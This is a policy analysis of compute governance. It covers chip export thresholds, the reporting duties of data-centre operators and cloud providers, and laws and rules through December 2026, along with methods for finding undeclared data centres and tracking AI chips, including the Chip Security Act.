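A performance limit is the easiest to apply, since anyone can calculate a chip's performance from its specification sheet. Chips made to fit just below the limit don't always show that it has failed. The limit of 4,800 total processing performance (TPP), however, does not mark the point at which a card becomes dangerous. If it did, the RTX 4090D would be a success, because gamers got their card and Chinese AI developers got less than they wanted. The RTX 4090D has 89% of the RTX 4090's TPP, so nine RTX 4090Ds have slightly more total TPP than eight RTX 4090s.

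Exempting chips according to how they are marketed is easier because makers already want to keep the consumer and data-centre markets apart. Nvidia charges far more for data-centre products, and since about the end of 2017 the licence for its gaming drivers has forbidden most use in data centres. But from late 2023 the press reported that Chinese workshops were taking RTX 4090s apart and refitting them with coolers suited to tightly packed servers. Later versions had 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount. The maker's label describes a card only as it left the factory, so a regulator that relies on labels also has to watch the trade in second-hand and modified cards.

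A quantity threshold best fits a rule for large data centres, because no gamer has a thousand graphics cards. Its weakness is that a seller sees only its own orders, but an inspector at a site can count every chip there, regardless of who supplied it or how it was labelled.

A rule on sites can define chips more broadly than a rule on sales, because a minimum site size can exclude private owners. It could count every chip above a low total processing performance (TPP), including gaming cards. The November 2026 rule instead uses the 2023 definitions of an advanced chip, which exclude the RTX 4090D. An exporter could therefore supply about 2,550 of these cards, which add up to 12 million TPP, to a data centre with Chinese customers without needing a licence under the new data-centre control.

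## Deciding who answers for a covered data centre

A rule covering data centres must specify who is responsible for complying with it. At Stargate Abilene, that could be the landlords, Oracle as owner of the chips, or OpenAI as their user. None of these companies could answer every question about the site, and each could stop different things from happening there.

### What each party knows and can stop

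The Biden administration met this problem in January 2025, when it rewrote a scheme for approving foreign data centres in advance. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), officials wanted the scheme to recognise that different companies may own a data centre, guard it, own the computers, control electronic access to them and use them. For an AI rule, four parties matter most:

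| Party | Knows | Usually doesn't know | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building operator | Power use, cooling, who rents each hall | Which chips are in the racks | A whole hall, by cutting its power |
| Chip owner | Number and type of chips, who sold them | What a tenant computes | The use of its own chips, by disconnecting them |
| Cloud provider | Who rents, how many chips and for how long | The customer's code and data | One customer's account |
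| Model developer | The model, its training compute, test results, every cloud it uses | What other tenants do | The training run itself |

One company often fills several of these roles, as Google does.

The building operator is the easiest to find, since it holds the permits and the grid contract, but cutting the power to a hall would switch off every customer in it. The developer knows the most about the model but also has the most reason to understate what it is doing. The cloud provider can act against one customer without disturbing the rest. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that the provider still controls the network even when a customer rents "bare metal" (whole servers on which the customer installs all the software), so it can act in that case too.

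If several parties must file reports, a regulator can compare them. Suppose a building operator reports 40 megawatts of demand and the chip owner declares 20,000 H100s. Those chips need 25.5 megawatts, or about 32 if cooling takes a fifth of the total. The other 8 megawatts could power ordinary servers or about 5,000 more H100s, and the regulator knows which companies to ask about the difference. This check is much weaker when one company files both reports.

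The regulator also has to decide whether to approve companies, sites or both. Under the 2025 scheme, which BIS repealed in November 2026, one kind of approval let a trusted company build in most of the world, and the other covered specified places up to a set size. Approving the company saves paperwork and makes its head office answerable, but a good record at headquarters is weak evidence that each site is well run.

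### The cloud provider's four roles

Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that cloud companies should act as intermediaries between AI developers and the government, much as banks do in preventing money laundering. Airlines play a similar role when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some people. A cloud company usually serves several AI developers, can see which customers are large, and can cut off any one of them at any time. Export controls can't do that once the chips have shipped. The paper's definition of a provider includes companies such as Meta that mainly supply themselves, so a developer couldn't avoid the rules by calling its computing internal.

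The provider's first role is security. It guards the building, updates the hardware's built-in software and keeps each customer's data separate, which protects model weights from theft. Heim and colleagues think good security practice by both provider and customer stops most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not state-backed hackers.

The provider acts as a record keeper by noting who rented which machines and when. It needs most of this information for billing, and it could hold the details until a regulator had legal grounds to ask for them. The provider also acts as a verifier by checking customers' claims against their activity. If a customer said it had trained several small models rather than one large one, for example, the provider would check whether the pattern of use fits.

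The provider's fourth role is enforcement. Before releasing the chips for a very large run, it could ask for proof that the developer has notified the government. It could also slow a suspicious job, suspend it or close the account.

Record keeping has the strongest case because it requires little that providers don't already do. The paper relies on published privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers, a small sample but probably enough to establish what appears on an invoice. Providers can verify the size and general type of a job, but not the training data or safety tests unless they see the customer's code or use special hardware features. Closing an account is technically easy, but blocking a particular model isn't, since the provider can't normally see which model is running.

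Somebody must also check the provider. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks and perhaps a licence to operate. They worry most about companies that supply their own computing power or have close financial ties to their customers, as Microsoft has with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic, because both sides gain from fast progress and might agree on a false report. For those cases they propose whistleblower schemes, rules on independence or direct inspection by the regulator. By the ownership figures for 2025, most of the largest developers are in one of these two positions. A scheme that relied on independent providers would therefore work worst for the biggest developers, so it has to include direct inspection from the start.

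### A tenant approaching a threshold

Suppose a start-up rents 20,000 H100s from one cloud company, in a country where developers must report any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. At 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, such a run takes:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

The start-up uses 480,000 chip-hours a day, so it would cross the threshold on day 145, after spending roughly $150 million at 2024 rents. A provider's duties might build up like this:

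| Day | Chip-hours used | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Identifies the company, its ultimate owner and whoever pays; asks what the chips are for |
| 72 | 35 million, half the total | Asks for an updated statement of use |
| 116 | 56 million, 80% | Asks for proof that the start-up has notified the regulator |
| 145 | 69 million | Reports the start-up if it has shown no such proof |

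The provider can calculate this from its billing records. The result is an upper limit on the compute the start-up could have used for training, given the assumed efficiency. If half the chip-hours went to answering users' questions, the largest possible training run by day 145 would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and no report would be due.

How soon a customer could reach the threshold depends heavily on how efficiently its chips run. Chips running at their full 16-bit speed would reach it on day 58, and at their full 8-bit speed on day 29. No real training run is that efficient. A provider that must never miss a reportable run would therefore have to start questioning customers within a month, and most of those customers would have done nothing reportable. Heim and colleagues say that a run of 10^26 FLOP needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of peak speed, but at 34% of the H100's 16-bit peak,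 about 38,000 would be enough. A provider that checked only customers with more than 60,000 H100s would miss some that could finish such a run within 90 days.

Now suppose the start-up rents its 20,000 chips from three cloud companies in turn, for 48 or 49 days each, moving the partly trained model each time. Each company sees about 23 million chip-hours, and none reaches the second row of the table. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers track the rate of computing as well as the total. About 7,900 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP within a year, so a rule could require providers to report any customer renting more chips than that on the first day of the rental. The regulator would then receive three reports and could add up the computing.

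It could do so only if all three named the same customer. The start-up might have signed each contract through a different shell company, so the check has to identify the people who ultimately own and control the tenant. Cloud companies already collect customers' names, bank details, the internet addresses they log in from and sometimes identity documents, but a customer can fake much of this. Heim and colleagues therefore point to the "enhanced due diligence" that banks carry out on risky clients, which can include paying for an intelligence report on a company's owners. If that cost $50,000, it would add 0.03% to the start-up's bill, but for a student renting one chip for a weekend, the same check would cost far more than the rental.

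Resale creates another gap. When a small cloud provider rents chips to Microsoft and Microsoft rents them to someone else, the small provider can identify only Microsoft. The duty should fall on whoever has the contract with the final user, and every reseller should have to pass it down.

### Reporting laws up to December 2026

Executive Order 14110 put duties on two of the four parties. Developers had to report training runs above its model threshold, their security measures and their test results. Companies that acquired, built or owned a very large cluster had to report its location and capacity. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry.

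In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule to carry this out. It would have required companies to report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months, and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days. BIS expected it to affect no more than 15 companies.

Another rule, which the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small, and report any that trained a very capable model. American customers would not have had to prove their identity, even if they rented 50,000 chips. Heim and colleagues note that critics thought the general identity check would do little against hackers, invade privacy and drive customers to foreign clouds. Their own proposal covers only frontier-scale customers, but it includes American ones.

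Neither proposal had become a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The identity rule also had a legal basis in an order Trump had signed in January 2021, but the instruction to write the reporting rule was no longer in force.

Three newer laws apply to developers. The EU AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model reaches the Act's training threshold, or once the developer knows that it will. The developer must also document how much computation and energy the training took, and protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an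 incident. None of the three laws requires site owners to declare their chips or cloud companies to confirm developers' figures.

Congress might override some of the state laws. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite a Politico report that a House Democrat was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill, so that it would override only weaker state laws and add audit requirements. That bill, too, was still pending at the start of December.

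Other laws register data centres because of their demand for electricity. KALW's *Governor Newsom signs bundle of data center regulations* reports that California's AB 1577 requires the state's Energy Commission to set up a registry process for data centre operators. The six laws signed with it deal with grid costs, water and environmental review. The September version of the federal Affordability and Jobs Act had a reporting section on data centre electricity demand. Legal 500 explains that this section defined a "data center entity" as an end-user, or a group of end-users at the same location, whose main purpose is to house computing, networking or storage equipment. Several tenants in one building could therefore count as a single entity, and their combined electricity figure would not show which of them runs a large AI cluster. The reporting duty in the signed law may differ.

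The EU already has an energy register that covers data centres well below most of the size thresholds proposed for AI. Heim and colleagues mention that data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report their power, energy use and data traffic, among other things. Five hundred kilowatts is enough for about 390 H100s.

| Law or proposal | Who reports | What an AI regulator would learn | What it still wouldn't know |
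|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, revoked | Developers and cluster owners | Large runs; location and size of clusters | Who rents each cluster |
| EU AI Act, in force | Developers | Which models are above the threshold, and their training compute | Whether the site's records agree |
| SB 53, in force, and RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers | Safety plans and incidents | Where the developer trains |
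| AB 1577, signed | Data centre operators | Who operates data centres in California | Probably the chips and tenants |
| Affordability and Jobs Act, September version | End-users, alone or in groups | Electricity demand | What the electricity is for |
| EU energy reporting, in force | Data centre owners and operators | Power and energy of fairly small sites | Whether the site does AI work at all |

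In California, one state agency will have a list of data centre operators and another receives incident reports from AI developers, but neither agency's records show which developer uses which data centre. Chip owners and cloud companies have this information. The easiest remedy may be for an energy register to also ask who owns the AI chips, how many there are, and which tenants use more than a set number. Lawmakers would have to explicitly authorise using the register for AI regulation, because an operator that supplied data for grid planning could reasonably object if an AI regulator used it to investigate a customer.

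### When owner, site and user are in different countries

An American company can own chips in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese developer. The United States can fine the owner, Malaysia can inspect the site, and China can question the developer, but no one country can do all three.

This arrangement became common after the United States restricted chip sales to China. Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent them in nearby countries. Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, said in a January 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

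In May 2025 BIS treated such renting mainly as a warning sign. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes the concern as training that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The remote access rule of November 2026 also covers most commercial work above its limit of about 750 H100s. A tenant at that limit would need over ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the rule is far stricter than any of the developer laws.

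The rule also makes suppliers learn about their customers' customers. An exporter has to ask whether a foreign data centre serves companies from China or the other listed countries, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads the rule as presuming that the exporter knows of a forbidden use if the data centre won't provide the information. National Law Review gives a milder reading, in which a refusal is a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping. The rule also applies to tenants from other countries that train or supply models for a Chinese company.

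The duty continues after delivery. Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents 700 of its H100s to a Chinese company, a total of 11.1 million TPP. If it rents the company another 100, the total passes the 12 million limit and the operator needs an American licence, even if the chips arrived a year ago. Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Companies can apply for an exclusion if they use the computing only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop.

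It isn't clear whether the limit applies to each Chinese tenant at a site or to all of them together. Ten tenants with 700 chips each could be counted separately or as one group with 7,000. Katten refers to access for "a" company, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) refers to "companies" and advises the industry to comment on how BIS adds up the total. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

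The rule may also face a challenge over BIS's powers. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. BIS now says its 2023 rules already covered renting to Chinese companies through third countries. Congress could settle the question for the future. According to Lau and colleagues, a revised bill that members wanted to attach to the annual defence act would permanently ban Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips.

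Even if the rule survives, it would give an AI regulator only limited information. The customer checks are for Chinese and other restricted ownership, so they would not flag a French or American tenant training a frontier model in the same building. Exporters and data centres mostly keep the records themselves. Because the rule applies to exports, it seems not to cover chips that never leave the United States. The host country's government may learn more. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

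A broader duty to report foreign tenants would conflict with privacy law and meet distrust. European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Chinese law requires companies to help Chinese intelligence services on request, so few American developers would want a Chinese provider to keep detailed records on them. Heim and colleagues suggest that, between allies, the provider should report to the customer's home government, which would share some of the information with the US government. For example, an American cloud provider with a German customer would report to the German government.

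This seems workable among countries that trust each other. It would do little between the United States and China, since each would have to rely on the other to pass on reports about its own companies. A treaty between them would need the host country and the chip owner to file separate declarations with a joint body, so that neither could conceal a tenant alone. If the data centre, the chip owner and the tenant are all in the same country, no outside party would report the tenant, and only inspection can make up for that.

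Heim and colleagues also discuss a "club" of countries that would sell advanced chips only to countries with proper oversight. The threat to withhold chips is credible while the United States and its allies control chip production, but it would also give other countries a strong reason to build their own supply.

### Whether a few giants would control the regulator

A rule for large data centres leaves the regulator overseeing a few very rich companies. Sastry and colleagues warned that such companies might capture the regulator. It would depend on them for data and expertise, and its staff might hope to work for them later.

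Events involving Nvidia in 2025 and 2026 show why people worry. Nvidia owns few large data centres, but it deals with the agency that would probably oversee them. Lau and colleagues relay a New York Times account of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer. Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and the order of events doesn't prove that the lawyers caused the transfer. In November 2026, after press reports and criticism from Congress, the department added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies.

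Independent oversight is the usual answer. Heim and colleagues want the new authority inside the Commerce Department, partly because the department also promotes industry and could weigh opportunity against risk. That looks like a mistake, because the United States once had a single commission to promote and regulate nuclear power, and Congress split it in 1974 because the two jobs conflicted. An AI regulator should at least have its own budget and inspectors, and should publish how many sites it inspected and what it found. It also has to be independent of the rest of the government. When BIS (2026) announced its remote access rule, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement between agencies.

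The second worry is that regulation would protect the largest companies from competition. A compliance programme that costs $1 million a year would be 0.03% of the price of 100,000 H100s, about 3% of the price of 1,000, and twice the price of 16. Exempting small sites answers most of this objection if the threshold is not very low. An exemption doesn't help a company that is about to cross the threshold, so duties should probably increase in steps.

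Exemptions also don't remove the cloud provider's conflict of interest. Anthropic rents chips from Google, which develops competing models. A law that made Google verify and police its customers would entitle it to ask Anthropic about its training plans, and perhaps to suspend Anthropic's work on suspicion. Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, might instead overlook a violation. Providers should therefore send records of large customers' use straight to the regulator, keep them from their own AI teams, and leave decisions about suspension to someone else. Heim and colleagues would let providers restrict a customer during an investigation, which would give them too much power over a competitor's training run.

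The third worry is state control. A government that can give orders to five companies can reach most of the world's AI compute, and could use that power against a critic as easily as against a dangerous developer. Heim and colleagues cite American surveillance orders in 2022 that covered more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Political pressure can also work without a legal order. According to Lau and colleagues, President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed Nvidia's directors in November 2026 to reinstate the chief executive who had just resigned, and the board did so. Directors who yield to that kind of pressure might also agree to drop a customer.

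Limiting the data a regulator collects protects against surveillance but not against misuse of the enforcement power. A regulator that receives only a tenant's name, number of chips and chip-hours can't read anyone's messages, but a government needs only those three facts to choose whom to cut off. Defenders of regulation can fairly reply that computing power is already concentrated, and that a law with published criteria might restrain a government more than leaving officials to make requests by private phone call. The law would do so only if it made it illegal for officials to seek a cut-off by any other route.

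Registration and identity checks are therefore much easier to justify than a power to cut off customers' access. If lawmakers want that power too, a court or an independent panel should have to approve each use, and the developer should get the reasons and a right of appeal, as Heim and colleagues also recommend. Appeals have to be quick, because a developer paying for 20,000 idle H100s during a six-month case would lose more than $170 million, which could ruin a small company even if it won.

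## Finding undeclared data centres and tracking chips

Registers and reporting duties work only for sites whose owners declare them. An owner who wanted to train a forbidden model could keep a site off the register, and a smuggler could supply it with chips that no regulator has on file. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any hardware capable of breaking an agreement has to be under control, and they split the work into three problems:

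- keeping monitored sites compliant, so that nobody uses the known chips for forbidden work;
- bringing new chips under watch, so that every chip leaving a factory ends up at a monitored site;
- finding hidden capacity, which means locating chips that already exist at undeclared sites.

Their main result is that the search for hidden capacity fails first as sites shrink. Inspectors can monitor a known chip as well in a group of 100 as in a group of 100,000, although a lower limit means more sites to inspect and higher costs. New chips come from so few factories, memory makers and packaging plants that governments can track them from the start. As a crude last resort, inspectors can cut the power to a declared site if they can't tell what it is doing, and governments can halt production if they lose track of new chips, but neither measure helps with an existing site that nobody knows about.

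Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals focus mostly on keeping monitored sites compliant. Two of the eight, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and one by Aguirre, contain no method for finding hidden sites.

The ranking of the three problems considers only technical difficulty, not politics. It assumes that inspectors can physically reach every declared chip and that every chip factory cooperates, and it doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. If a government refused to admit inspectors, the supposedly easy problem could become the hardest.

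### What a site looks like from outside

A large AI site needs a lot of cooling equipment, most of it outdoors. The table shows how this clue becomes weaker for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about one kilowatt per H100.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Electricity customers with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of tall cooling towers, or large water-cooled chillers | Bitcoin mines, smelters, paper mills, large hospitals |
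| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or concrete pad | Hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | Millions of medium-sized businesses |

A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A row of cooling towers beside such a small building is therefore unusual, which gives an analyst who sees one in satellite images a good reason to investigate.

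A site with 1,000 H100s is small enough not to need cooling towers, and its chillers look like those of a hotel, hospital or supermarket. About 3% of the roughly 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States have central chillers, so a list of candidate sites would include about 177,000 buildings. A site with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and uses the kind of air-conditioning units found on 43% of commercial buildings, or about 2.5 million.

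The main test of these limits comes from an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which sorts data centres from other buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 megawatts in the test and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster. Four sites are a very small sample. A classifier that could really find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about once in 16 tries:

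0.5^4 ≈ 0.06

Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many larger sites the test included. If there were only ten, a classifier that normally misses a quarter of large sites would have about a 6% chance of finding them all. They acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better.

The limit also depends on heat rather than computing power. Newer chips do more computing per megawatt, so a site full of them could exceed 10,000 H100-equivalents while its cooling plant looked much like a less powerful site's from above.

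Electricity records are a second clue, because a data centre's demand hardly changes between day and night, while most businesses use far more power by day. A utility can easily spot a customer that takes 10 megawatts around the clock, but it can't tell from the load alone whether the customer is running AI or, for example, mining cryptocurrency. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A steady load of one megawatt could also come from a cold store or telephone exchange, and a load of 100 kilowatts wouldn't stand out.

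Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining images with electricity records because they are independent, but the two sources are only partly independent. A hospital has both a chiller plant and a steady night-time load, so it could cause a false alarm in both searches, as could a bitcoin mine. The combination is better at ruling out offices and shops, whose demand falls in the evening, than at telling an AI site from a hospital.

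Some methods also need permission or cooperation. Satellites can photograph any country without permission. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures but need access to the airspace. Electricity records are available only if the utility agrees to share them. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise from cooling machinery have to be near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country. Permits, sales records and whistleblowers can help find data centres of any size, though they too reveal less about small ones.

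All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. Deliberate concealment weakens every method, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors then couldn't entirely rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. They consider a site of 100,000 difficult to conceal. They guess that nobody can trace on the order of a million H100-equivalents of hardware, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

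The reporting threshold that looked easiest to defend for a national law, between 1,000 and 10,000 H100s, is therefore in the range where outside detection is weakest. Because the regulator can't count on detecting sites of that size from outside, it needs to know where the chips went.

### Following chips from the factory

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because several data centres can work together on one training run, so the size of each building may reveal little. They also point out that few companies make the chips, and that chips are closer than buildings to what the rules are meant to regulate. They would still monitor data centres. Scher later led the proposal for a 16-chip limit.

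A register would track chips from the factory onward. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company orders 8,000 accelerators. The designer records each chip's serial number when it leaves the packaging plant, and the server assembler reports which chips went into each of 1,000 servers. The importer confirms delivery, and the cloud company confirms installation. If only 7,200 chips arrive, the register shows who last had the other 800. The regulator can then question that company without having to search for an undeclared data centre.

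Both the buyer and the seller should also report sales of used chips, since a seller who reported alone could invent a buyer. Broken chips must stay on the register until someone reliable sees them destroyed. If 5% of a million registered chips fail each year, owners could otherwise report 50,000 chips a year as scrap and then sell them.

A regulator can send inspectors to check that a chip is still at its registered location. Scher and Thiergart say this could start immediately, with inspectors counting the chips in each data centre and installing cameras to make sure they stay there. However, the host country has to let the inspectors in.

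The alternative is to have the chip prove its location remotely. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways:

greatest possible distance ≈ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away and would need at least 38 milliseconds. A slow reply alone doesn't show that the chip is far away, because a busy network can delay a reply from a nearby chip. The method also needs a server close enough to the chip. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a 5-millisecond reply to a server there would not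 rule out China.

Scher and Thiergart see the secret key as the main weakness, because somebody who extracted it could make another machine respond in the chip's place. They think remote checks probably need better security than existing chips have. But an owner may prefer these checks to a visit, since they don't require physical access and can reveal only a chip's general location.

Neither kind of check shows who is using the chip, and a Chinese developer can rent one that never leaves Malaysia. A chip located in Shenzhen may also be there legally. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China. Whoever runs the location checks therefore has to compare the results with the export licences.

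Registration works best for chips that nobody has sold yet. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors need to search for hidden capacity only once, when an agreement begins. But chips that escaped that first search would remain useful for years. Suppose a million H100-equivalents stayed hidden while the world's total grew from 20 million to 180 million, as it would in two years if it kept tripling. The hidden share would fall from 5% to about 0.6%, and yet those chips, if someone could run them together, would still reach 10^26 FLOP in three days:

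10^26 ÷ (10^6 × 10^15 × 0.40) = 250,000 seconds ≈ 3 days

### Chips that went elsewhere

The diversions that prosecutors have described are much smaller than the estimated total. In November 2025, American prosecutors charged four people over exports to China that included 400 Nvidia A100s, equivalent to about 126 H100s. Vietnam Star reports that the Justice Department has investigated alleged smuggling rings that moved more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, that would be roughly 5,100 chips, or fewer if the smugglers charged a premium.

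The two cases together come to less than 2% of 300,000 H100-equivalents, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI may have overestimated, but criminal cases are a poor measure of the total because they include only the shipments that investigators found and could take to court.

Megaspeed, the Singapore data centre company, might be a far bigger case. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren saying that chips sold to Megaspeed were reportedly turning up in data centres and at a data centre project in Shanghai. She accused Huang of claiming to have counted every one of the company's chips. If both claims are true, a single count did not stop the chips from moving later, which is a reason to repeat checks after delivery.

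These are a critic's allegations, and nobody has published a count of the diverted chips. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) puts Megaspeed's contracts at $13.3 billion, which doesn't show how many chips left their approved location, if any did. Megaspeed says it complies with export law and will cooperate with the American authorities, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The Commerce Department restricted Megaspeed and six other companies from South-East Asia in November 2026.

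### The Chip Security Act

In early December 2026, Congress was close to making some of this tracking compulsory. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). That June, he filed a version for inclusion in the annual defence act (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

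The June text would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism has to allow a reliable check on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or to any other country that Commerce names. Commerce could accept:

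- regular audits or inventories at the approved site;
- regular statements from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it still controls all its chips;
- location checks by timed messages to a trusted server;
- any other method that gives significant confidence.

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies, which suits an industry with a few very large owners. Microsoft could vouch for its own data centres abroad, while a new cloud company in a country with a smuggling problem might have to accept location checks. The June text also lets Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and current user, much like the one a treaty body would need. Commerce could demand the information for this record from anyone involved in designing, selling, distributing or guarding the chips.

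Tracking chips inside the United States, where most of the known large AI sites are, would require another source of information because the Act does not apply there. The Act also seems to leave out a chip already installed in Malaysia until it moves or changes hands, though Commerce could still check where it is. Gaming cards are excluded because the Act covers only products designed or marketed for data centres, the same test that export controls use.

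The text does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, locks that stop a chip from working outside a permitted area, or physical changes to hardware. It also allows Commerce to waive the requirements if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage and other powers can't solve the problem.

By 11 November the Senate's version of the defence act included the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the chip bill in the final defence package, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. People familiar with the talks told her the chip bill had changed very little. Congress still had to pass the defence package, and it has passed one every year for half a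 century.

If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026 with the June deadlines intact, Commerce would report to Congress by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and finalise them by the end of the year. Its first report assessing possible improvements to the mechanisms would be due by the end of 2028. Stronger requirements might not arrive until 2030.

### Objections to location checks

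The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said to him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives never put that in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

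Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a program that lets customers monitor their chips and can show which country the chips are in. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes its free general release in May. On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's first appearance in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would make the program compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, adds that BIS uses the program's records in its audits and that Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

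The program covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at that point, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. If each were about as fast as an H100, that would be roughly half a percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Nvidia has shown that it can locate cooperating customers' chips, but it had earlier declined to say whether the program could prevent smuggling. A smuggler who diverts a server before installation has no reason to run Nvidia's software. But if the customer has promised to run it, missing replies would at least give investigators a lead.

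Nvidia also argued in October that the diversion found by the authorities and the press was "a drop in the ocean" beside the computing power China already had. That may be fair for the proven cases, but Epoch AI estimates that all smuggled hardware amounts to between 27% and 143% of what Chinese companies officially held at the end of 2025.

CSET concluded in September 2026 that timed location checks were the cheapest option, according to an Infobae report based on MIT Technology Review's account. Auditors have to travel to every site, whereas a server can send a message to any chip connected to the internet.

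Chinese officials warned Nvidia against tracking features and possible "backdoors and vulnerabilities", Vietnam Star reports. The June text of the Act partly addresses this concern, since it says it doesn't direct Commerce to require anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. But a Chinese buyer still has little reason to trust software that an American company wrote and an American agency audits. A treaty with China would probably have to rely on joint inspections, or on checks that both sides had designed and examined.

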